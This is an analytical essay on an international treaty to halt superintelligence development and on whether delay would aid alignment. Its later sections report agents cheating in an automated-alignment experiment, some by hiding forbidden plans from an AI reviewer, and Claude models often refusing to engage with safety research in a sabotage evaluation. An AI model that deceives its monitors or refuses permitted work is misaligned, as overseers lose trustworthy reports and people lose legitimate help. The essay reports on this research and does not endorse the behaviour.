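Each government would first identify the researchers who matter most. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a few hundred are critical. American and Chinese officials would interview people who used to do the banned work, possibly with an observer from the researcher's own country. They would also track where these people worked, so a secret project would have trouble hiring many of them unnoticed.

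Whistleblowers could report what the interviews missed. The draft would cancel any confidentiality agreement that stopped them from reporting and offer them and their families asylum. Scher also suggests paying them. The American securities regulator gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country could face up to 20 such visits a year. But the executive council would have to approve each visit by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. This seems a serious flaw in a treaty meant mainly to reassure the two countries about each other. Each would also use its own spies and satellites, which the other could not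 veto.

People who discovered a better method in secret would still need a large cluster to get the most out of it. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Inspectors reviewing the code for runs on registered chips might notice an unfamiliar method and ask where it came from.

Making the research a crime would also deter most people from doing it. Scher guesses that effort would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, an efficiency gain that now takes a year would take between 10 and 100 years. He calls the guess speculative, but it matters because the limits on chips would soon stop working if progress continued at close to its old rate.

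Scher says governments could start using interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work almost immediately, but methods for proving what chips are running need much more research. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and AI that can do research would make it worse. A secret project today needs experts, any of whom might talk. If AI could do their work, the project would need only chips and a copy of the model. Monitoring AI systems closely does at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

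### Could governments lose the chance?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that governments may one day agree they need a treaty like this but no longer be able to enforce it. Barnett describes fifteen ways this could happen, in four groups: governments lose track of the chips, limits on training stop working, someone builds a catastrophically dangerous model, or political obstacles arise. He thinks governments could reverse some of the political problems, such as a refusal to accept inspectors. He considers five of the fifteen almost impossible to reverse, including advances in algorithms and the creation of a dangerous model.

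Much of the argument depends on how few chips a trained model needs to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to check every small cluster that might be able to run it. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, since ordinary training leaves copies of the weights on many machines.

Barnett points to four trends that he thinks could close the window:

- AI chips are spreading to more countries and owners, through both smuggling and legal sales.
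- Researchers keep publishing better ways to train a model across distant sites.
- Companies are racing to automate AI research.
- Models are becoming more capable, and one may soon be dangerous enough that its existence is a problem.

Algorithms are also becoming more efficient, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year depending on the study. At the low end, after a year of progress, 16 unregistered chips could do in eight months what now takes them two years. At the high end, they would need 12 days. The draft's limit on unregistered chips would remain useful for a while in the first case and be nearly worthless in the second.

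The evidence on chips is mixed, because the largest data centres still hold most of the world's AI computing power. Barnett accepts this but argues that the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total. He has a point, since 1,000 hidden H100s could finish a banned run in 12 days, however many other chips were registered.

The automation of research is more urgent, and it may already be partly too late to act. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially help to build one that could cause a catastrophe directly. He assumes that no existing model meets this definition, so his plan lets people run them without monitoring. The draft treaty made a similar assumption in 2025. This assumption is harder to defend now that Anthropic has declared, based on a forecast, that it has met its threshold for AI-accelerated research.

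A treaty negotiated now would probably have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Open-weight models make this especially difficult. The draft allows up to 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory in an unregistered cluster. Kimi K3's weights are slightly too large for that at 1.4 terabytes, but other leading open models take up about 1 terabyte and would fit.

Nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so Barnett recommends acting early. The same reasoning would have supported acting in any earlier year, and it is no guide to how much a government should spend. But his immediate proposals are fairly inexpensive. He wants governments to count chips, encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning it, fund research on monitoring, and exchange information with China. He also wants chipmaking to stay concentrated in a few places. Export controls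 could undermine that in the long run if they help China build a separate industry. Most of these steps would be worthwhile even for a government that never wanted a halt, if only because they would make smuggling harder.

### Chips and enriched uranium

The obvious model for chip inspections is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to weapons. Its inspectors weigh and measure the material and compare the results with the operator's records. They look for losses as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, either of which is roughly enough for a first bomb. The agency monitors more than 700 facilities, and Scher and colleagues quote its count of over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

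This system took decades to build. The agency opened in 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, came into force in 1970. Iraq belonged to the treaty and still ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. The agency responded in 1997 with a model agreement that gave it broader rights to look for undeclared material. Setting up a chip register within 120 days would be much faster.

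India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, withdrew and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran concealed enrichment work that foreign intelligence later helped to expose. The treaty has 191 parties, and its record is usually considered good because many more countries could have built a bomb. The same record would not be good enough for superintelligence if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

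Like enriched uranium, advanced chips require rare equipment and large, specialised plants to make, so governments can watch production. Both also have valuable peaceful uses, and a country can get access to them in return for accepting inspections. Chips may be easier to control at the source, since only ASML makes the best lithography machines, while several countries have learned to build centrifuges.

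Once produced, chips are harder to police than uranium. The computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is set by physics. Uranium is radioactive and leaves traces that inspectors can find on a wall years later, but a chip used for a banned training run looks the same as any other. An owner can also switch a chip from permitted to forbidden work in minutes. Most importantly, a developer can copy a trained model as often as it likes, whereas a country has to build each bomb separately.

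The nuclear system also inspects mostly countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept only limited, voluntary inspections. An AI treaty would have to inspect the two leading AI powers most closely.

The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for that. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side let the other carry out hundreds of inspections in the first few years. But those inspectors counted large missiles owned by governments, whereas AI chips are small, number in the millions and belong mostly to companies. In CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert said that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties. That seems right, at least for the limits on research.

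### Would countries cheat, and would enforcement start a war?

Scher and colleagues expect some countries to be tempted to cheat, so they propose several overlapping ways to detect it. A large secret project would need chips, power, builders and researchers, and any of these could reveal it. They also argue that cheating would be irrational, because whoever built superintelligence first would be killed along with everyone else. But a president who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might still think superintelligence is worth cheating for.

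Detection looks good enough to deter large training projects. It looks much weaker for small groups working on algorithms, who may leave little evidence in satellite images or financial records. Even if their work went undetected for a while, they could not easily use it on a large scale without registered chips.

A country could also cheat openly by expelling the inspectors from a site with, say, 100,000 H100s. At the speed the draft assumes, the site could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, about five times the size of GPT-4's, in 12 days. The country would first have to replace any slow cables, and one such run might well produce nothing catastrophic. Still, other governments would have very little time to respond, and the draft gives an accused country five days just to explain itself.

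Destroying the world's AI chips and the factories that make them would give much more warning, perhaps a decade. Scher and colleagues decided against this because it would also end the chips' useful work. They mention softer options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters. The switches would have to be extremely secure, since a hacker who controlled them could shut down much of the world's AI.

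The draft's penalties start with closer monitoring, confiscated hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage, seize or bomb the data centres of any country that appeared to be building superintelligence, even one that had never signed. The attacking member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its registered chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

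This is the most alarming part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against weapons programmes they fear, and that clear rules would make misuse less likely. They cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges, the 1998 bombing of Iraq, and the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025. In each case, a country with nuclear weapons attacked one without them. It is hard to imagine China accepting an American strike on a data centre near Beijing because a treaty allowed it, or the United States accepting a Chinese strike on the same grounds. The main penalty for cheating by either country would be that the other started racing again.

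Force is a more credible threat against weaker countries, but mistakes are possible there too. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of faulty intelligence about its weapons. A data centre that trains forbidden models also looks much like one that runs a bank's computer systems. Under the draft, the executive council reviews each attack afterwards, but it needs consensus to act, so a leading power could block any finding against itself.

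Whether this risk is acceptable depends on the alternative. Scher and colleagues consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and someone who agrees could reasonably accept some danger of a limited war to avoid it. Someone who thinks the chance is far smaller should probably prefer a treaty without the military clause, even if it is easier to break. Scher and colleagues note that similar treaties often leave the use of force implicit.

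### Where governments stand

No government has adopted anything like the draft, and Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will did not exist. They suggest working toward a treaty in stages, starting with joint declarations, better communication and limited exchanges of information. The AI hotline that the White House agreed to set up with China in September fits the early stages. So does an understanding from 2024 that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

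Britain is seeking a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to accept that people must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He wants a deal during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that this "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. These requirements would make AI development more open to outsiders, but they would not limit training or create a register of chips.

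The compact also promises to keep people in control of AI, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. Britain's own AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations", with no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If governments took this promise literally, it could therefore become a reason to stop building such systems.

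Britain has chosen to seek this agreement before passing its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). British companies could therefore wait years for rules that depend on other countries. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the effort needs the support of both the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, so Britain will at least meet them there.

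The American position is hard to reconcile with the draft. President Trump has rejected global control of AI, and his administration prefers voluntary reviews at home. The Chinese government has been more willing to discuss international institutions, and in July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But its proposal gave sharing the technology as much emphasis as safety, and China has not offered to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

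The United States might be able to offer China access to AI chips in return for inspections. The draft would normally allow members to sell each other AI chips, so the United States would have to drop most of its export controls on chips for China. American officials would find that hard to accept while they see China as a military rival. But Beijing has objected to those controls for years, and there are few other things Washington could offer.

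## Whether the time gained would make AI better aligned

Most people who want to restrict AI for the sake of alignment rely on the same argument, whether they would restrict chips, models or training runs:

1. The restriction delays dangerous AI.
2. People, or AI systems working for them, spend the delay on alignment research.
3. The research succeeds before the restriction ends.
4. Developers use the results.

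If any step fails completely, the delay does nothing for alignment, though each step can partly succeed. One extra year of intense research could easily do more for alignment than five extra years with hardly any.

### How long a delay can last

The limits that American companies and lawmakers are considering would delay dangerous AI by somewhere between a few days and about a year, on the estimates given earlier. An international agreement could last longer, but better algorithms would gradually undermine it. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If the leader stops, a group outside the agreement with a fraction of the leader's compute would catch up after:

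time to catch up = 8 months × log₂(1 / fraction)

A group with a tenth of the compute would need about 27 months, and a group with a hundredth would need almost four and a half years. These estimates are uncertain because the halving time could be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which puts the first figure between 17 months and almost four years. Research would probably slow down if a ban left fewer people and chips to do it, or speed up if AI took over the work.

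Carlsmith concludes that an agreement based on compute could hold for at least a few years, but doubts it could hold for decades. He also thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for alignment research.

### Who would do the research

Few of the restrictions so far require anyone to do alignment research. OpenAI spent much of its summer pause on containment, and a company under a cap on capability research could use the spare chips to serve customers. Alignment researchers are also scarce, and people think more slowly than AI. Carlsmith therefore emphasizes getting AI systems to do the research safely. A restriction that shut everything down would hinder this work, because researchers would need capable models and many chips to run them.

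Amodei's waiting period should help alignment more than slowing safety and capability research equally, because a company's safety researchers could use a new model before its capability researchers. This holds only if companies don't pass off capability research as safety work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who advocate a long halt, doubt that people are intelligent enough to solve alignment and would first use the time to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith thinks this would probably take more than a decade, since scientists would have to develop the methods, produce the enhanced people and then wait for them to do the research at the speed of a biological brain. Copying a human brain into software would avoid that last delay, but he thinks the technology is far off and cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. Either plan would need something like the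 draft treaty to hold for a very long time.

### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence that AI can speed up alignment research comes from an experiment at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten alignment failures, one at a time, in small open-weight models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. The failures included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8.

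For each failure, four agents surveyed the existing research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and posted the score for the others to read. The agents could not see the test questions or train on a stronger model's answers. A separate program scored each method on three to five benchmarks:

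share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The program then took the geometric mean of these shares, so the agents had to improve on every benchmark. A method that closed 40% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 27%. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made a model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

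The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their top methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had never been told about, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers for ideas. All had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and their ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after about six hours of work on average. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers were paid $150.

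The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Researchers at frontier companies might also have done better with more time. The experiment shows that agents can search through many methods quickly and cheaply, which is useful even if a person with the same chance to experiment would have beaten them.

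A smaller test came closer to how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The result scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The winning method used only about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise the model's score on that same kind of audit, which covered only the ten failures.

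The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating was rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but some agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed their proposals. None of the cheating affected the reported methods. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a future agent might try harder.

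They did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers now produce much of a model's capability. They also expect harder failures to appear only when a model works on its own for days. An experiment on such a failure might take two weeks instead of 30 minutes, and a team can run only 26 two-week experiments in a row in a year. More chips would let the team run more experiments at once, but it would still need the results of one set before designing the next. Extra time would help most with this kind of research, because faster researchers can't do much to shorten it.

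### Research that nobody can easily score

Much of alignment research has no score like the one the agents were trying to raise. Someone has to decide which questions matter, whether an experiment is relevant to future models, and when the evidence is good enough to proceed.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one part of this, the ability to tell a good research proposal from a bad one. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety experiments. Experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The test used only judgments that the researchers felt strongly confident about, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs.

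The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, and because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may not have done much better than chance. It scored 69% on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions.

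The test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose points wherever they were wrong. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which would have taught researchers more. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* also objected that neither side had enough resources to form a considered opinion. It may be more worrying that the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time before they talked and before the filtering. If experts can't agree on which research is promising, they may waste much of any extra time.

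Poor judgment matters more if AI does most of the research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. They argue that the plan could produce a convincing safety assessment of a badly misaligned model, even if no AI involved was trying to deceive anyone. Developers train models partly on human approval, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people don't notice. Models also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might put "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal to the model what it was being tested for.

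Combining test results is another problem. Suppose ten tests each have a 20% chance of missing a hidden fault. The chance that all ten miss it is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, if their errors are independent, but it is still 20% if they all share the same blind spot. Agents that share weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, so a safety assessment that treats their results as independent will greatly underestimate the chance of missing a fault.

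People make errors like this too. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. In most sciences, a mistake can go uncorrected for a while without serious harm, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that alignment researchers may discover theirs only after somebody has deployed a dangerous model.

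The evidence on deliberate sabotage is somewhat more encouraging. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would undermine safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no cases of sabotage, although two Claude models often refused to engage with the research. The models are about a year old, so the result is weak evidence about the ones companies use now.

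AI therefore seems ready to speed up work on failures that researchers can already measure, but much less ready to identify what else might be wrong. Capability researchers face less of this problem, because they can usually test whether a model has become more capable. Without some restriction, automation may well speed up capability research more than alignment research.

### Getting developers to use the results

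Companies have good reasons to adopt an alignment method that is cheap and improves their product. If 2,400 examples can achieve much of what a full training programme does, nobody will need to force companies to use them. But a company under pressure could save money by cutting back on more expensive methods, such as monitoring like OpenAI's, which takes a lot of compute. A law that required companies to show evidence of safety before proceeding would help, if assessors could judge the evidence.

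This would be harder between countries, because the assessors might include people from a rival government. Carlsmith thinks a leading country might have to give up its advantage in algorithms to get approval for its next model, and any secret project elsewhere could use what leaked. Countries could keep their methods to themselves if nobody was allowed to proceed, but then the agreement would have no way to end, even after the research had succeeded.

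Nor can anyone make the owners of open-weight models retrain the copies they already have.

### One or two years, or many

Amodei believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, partly because he considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In his November essay, he argues that careful training and a better view of what happens inside a model can lower the risk of disaster, so building AI is not like rolling dice with fixed odds.

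Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even with help from AI. They call the companies' plans for getting that help "nebulous". Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't really argue for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

Disagreement over whether extra time would help is mostly about what kind of problem alignment is. If developers mainly need to be more careful with methods they already have, they could achieve a lot in a year or two. OpenAI's containment failures in 2026 and the ten failures in Anthropic's experiment look like this kind of problem. If alignment needs a discovery that nobody has made yet, it is much harder to say how long it will take. Supervising an AI that is more capable than its supervisors looks more like this second kind of problem.

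Amodei and Lifland are also talking about different amounts of risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe starts at 20% and halves with every two years of research. Two years would cut it to 10%, but getting it below 1% would take almost nine. On these invented numbers, two years would help a great deal, as Amodei says, but would still leave far too much risk, as Lifland says.

The same example shows when further delay would do more harm than good. By Carlsmith's test, waiting another year makes sense only if that year's research lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than the yearly risk of death that safe superintelligence would remove. Bostrom puts that risk at 2.5% for people alive today, based on an average of 40 years left to live, which Carlsmith thinks is too high.

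| What delay puts at risk | Yearly risk | Delay stops being worthwhile after |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today, using Bostrom's figure | 2.5% | about 2.5 years |
| People alive today, using Carlsmith's figure | 0.75% | about 6 years |
| The survival of civilisation | 0.1% | about 12 years |

Whether to delay depends more on how fast the risk of an AI catastrophe falls than on how high it is. If people are going to build superintelligence eventually and research isn't making it safer, waiting only adds other dangers, even if the chance of catastrophe is 99%. For this reason, Carlsmith disagrees with advocates who would keep a pause in place until there is a formal proof of safety. The other dangers could also change during the delay, because existing AI might help cure diseases or make biological weapons easier to build.

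### Rivals and the value of a lead

The most common objection is that careful developers would slow down and careless ones would overtake them. The most powerful AI would then come from people who had done less to align it, or who had aligned it with values that most people would hate. Carlsmith thinks advocates of restraint have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. A permanent dictatorship supported by AI would be a disaster even if the AI did exactly what it was told.

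The usual reply to the objection that China would overtake a slower America is that Chinese developers would have less to copy. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes China's strategy as "fast follow", which includes working hard to catch up in chipmaking. It argues that China is most likely to lead in applications of AI, such as manufacturing. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because China could still overtake America if America stopped.

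A country with a large lead can afford to slow down for longer, and chip controls could help it in two ways. They could increase the lead itself, and they could make the rival close it more slowly. If speeds are measured relative to normal American progress, the lead lasts for:

time until overtaken = lead / (rival's speed − leader's speed)

Suppose that America leads by six months of normal progress. The table shows how long it could slow down before China caught up.

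| Chinese progress | If America stops | If America goes at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 6 months | 12 months |
| Three-quarters speed | 8 months | 24 months |
| Half speed | 12 months | No limit |

Slowing China's AI development by 25% adds only two months if America stops its own completely, but it doubles the time available if America continues at half speed. Chip controls and a moderate American slowdown therefore work better together than either might seem to alone. Lifland and his colleagues want something similar as a fallback if negotiations with China fail. America would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down.

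It is hard to measure how much chip controls slow China. Anthropic partly credits them for democracies' lead in computing power. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. But many algorithmic discoveries have needed very few chips, and Chinese models are only months behind.

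America also might not use a longer lead to slow down, especially since the present export controls give its own companies priority for chips. *alesziegler's quick takes*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, favors easing the controls, on the theory that less competition between America and China would make an international pause easier to agree on. That might be right if China were close to agreeing to a pause, but at the moment easing the controls would mean giving up a fairly dependable source of delay for a speculative one.

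### A jump when the limits end

Another objection is that chips and ideas would pile up during a pause, and a developer could use all of them at once when it ended.

Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple every year, as in the earlier examples, and governments ban large training runs for two years without limiting anything else. The first run after the ban could use 9 × 9 = 81 times as much effective compute as the last run before it. Raw compute grew somewhat more than that from GPT-3 to Llama 3.1 405B, but over four years and with other models in between.

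A jump of that size would be particularly bad for alignment research, because developers learn what goes wrong with each generation of models before they build the next. Using each generation to help align its successor works best when the gap between them is small. A jump would also give the rest of society less time to adapt.

The size of the jump depends on what the restriction covers. After two years, it would be about 11-fold if chips kept accumulating but algorithms improved at a tenth of their usual rate, and about 1.25-fold if the number of chips also stayed fixed. The objection is therefore much stronger against a simple ban on training than against the draft treaty, which also limits chips and research.

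Governments could also raise a limit gradually, for example through checkpoints like Carlsmith's. But this works only if the restriction ends in an orderly way. If a treaty collapsed or a new government suddenly repealed a law, companies would have a strong incentive to use their spare chips immediately.

### Who gains power from a restriction

Aligning AI with the values of a handful of people would do little for everyone else. How far a restriction concentrates power depends on its form. A company that slows down by itself, if anything, gives up power. A domestic regulator can approve or reject models without owning any, just as America's aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them.

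The danger is greater when governments merge their AI projects into one, or when a single country uses military superiority to stop everyone else. The United States and China have no neutral body above them to act as a domestic regulator would, so whoever enforces the limits might also control the most powerful AI. Checking that nobody anywhere is secretly improving algorithms could require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than chip inspections.

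Unrestricted development could concentrate power too. A company whose AI greatly speeds up its own research might leave every competitor behind, and a government with that AI might need little cooperation from its citizens. Slower progress would give legislatures and courts more time to prepare. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date. These precautions are sensible, but an expiry date could bring back the problem of a sudden jump, so the bodies would need a plan for ending the limits gradually.

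### Resilience as an alternative

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for putting less effort into buying time and more into making society harder to damage. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of its effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change. They want to reform institutions, and they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

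Resilience helps even if some developers ignore a limit. A well-protected hospital network is harder to attack whether the attacker uses an American model, a downloaded Chinese one or none at all. Britain's cybersecurity agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen by November. A government can also improve its defences without China's agreement, and would benefit from them even if the worst fears about AI proved wrong.

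Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The alignment experiments fit this pattern, since agents did well when they had a score to raise and models did poorly at judging proposals. If the gap lasts, AI may take longer to become dangerous, but it will also be less help with the hardest parts of alignment.

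Resilience works best against damage that people can survive and learn from. It would do much less against a misaligned superintelligence that could get around any defence people built, so someone who expects such a system within a few years will want restrictions as well. Better defences also take time to build. Mythos Preview found software flaws faster than maintainers could patch them, so a delay before attackers get similar models gives maintainers more time to fix the flaws.
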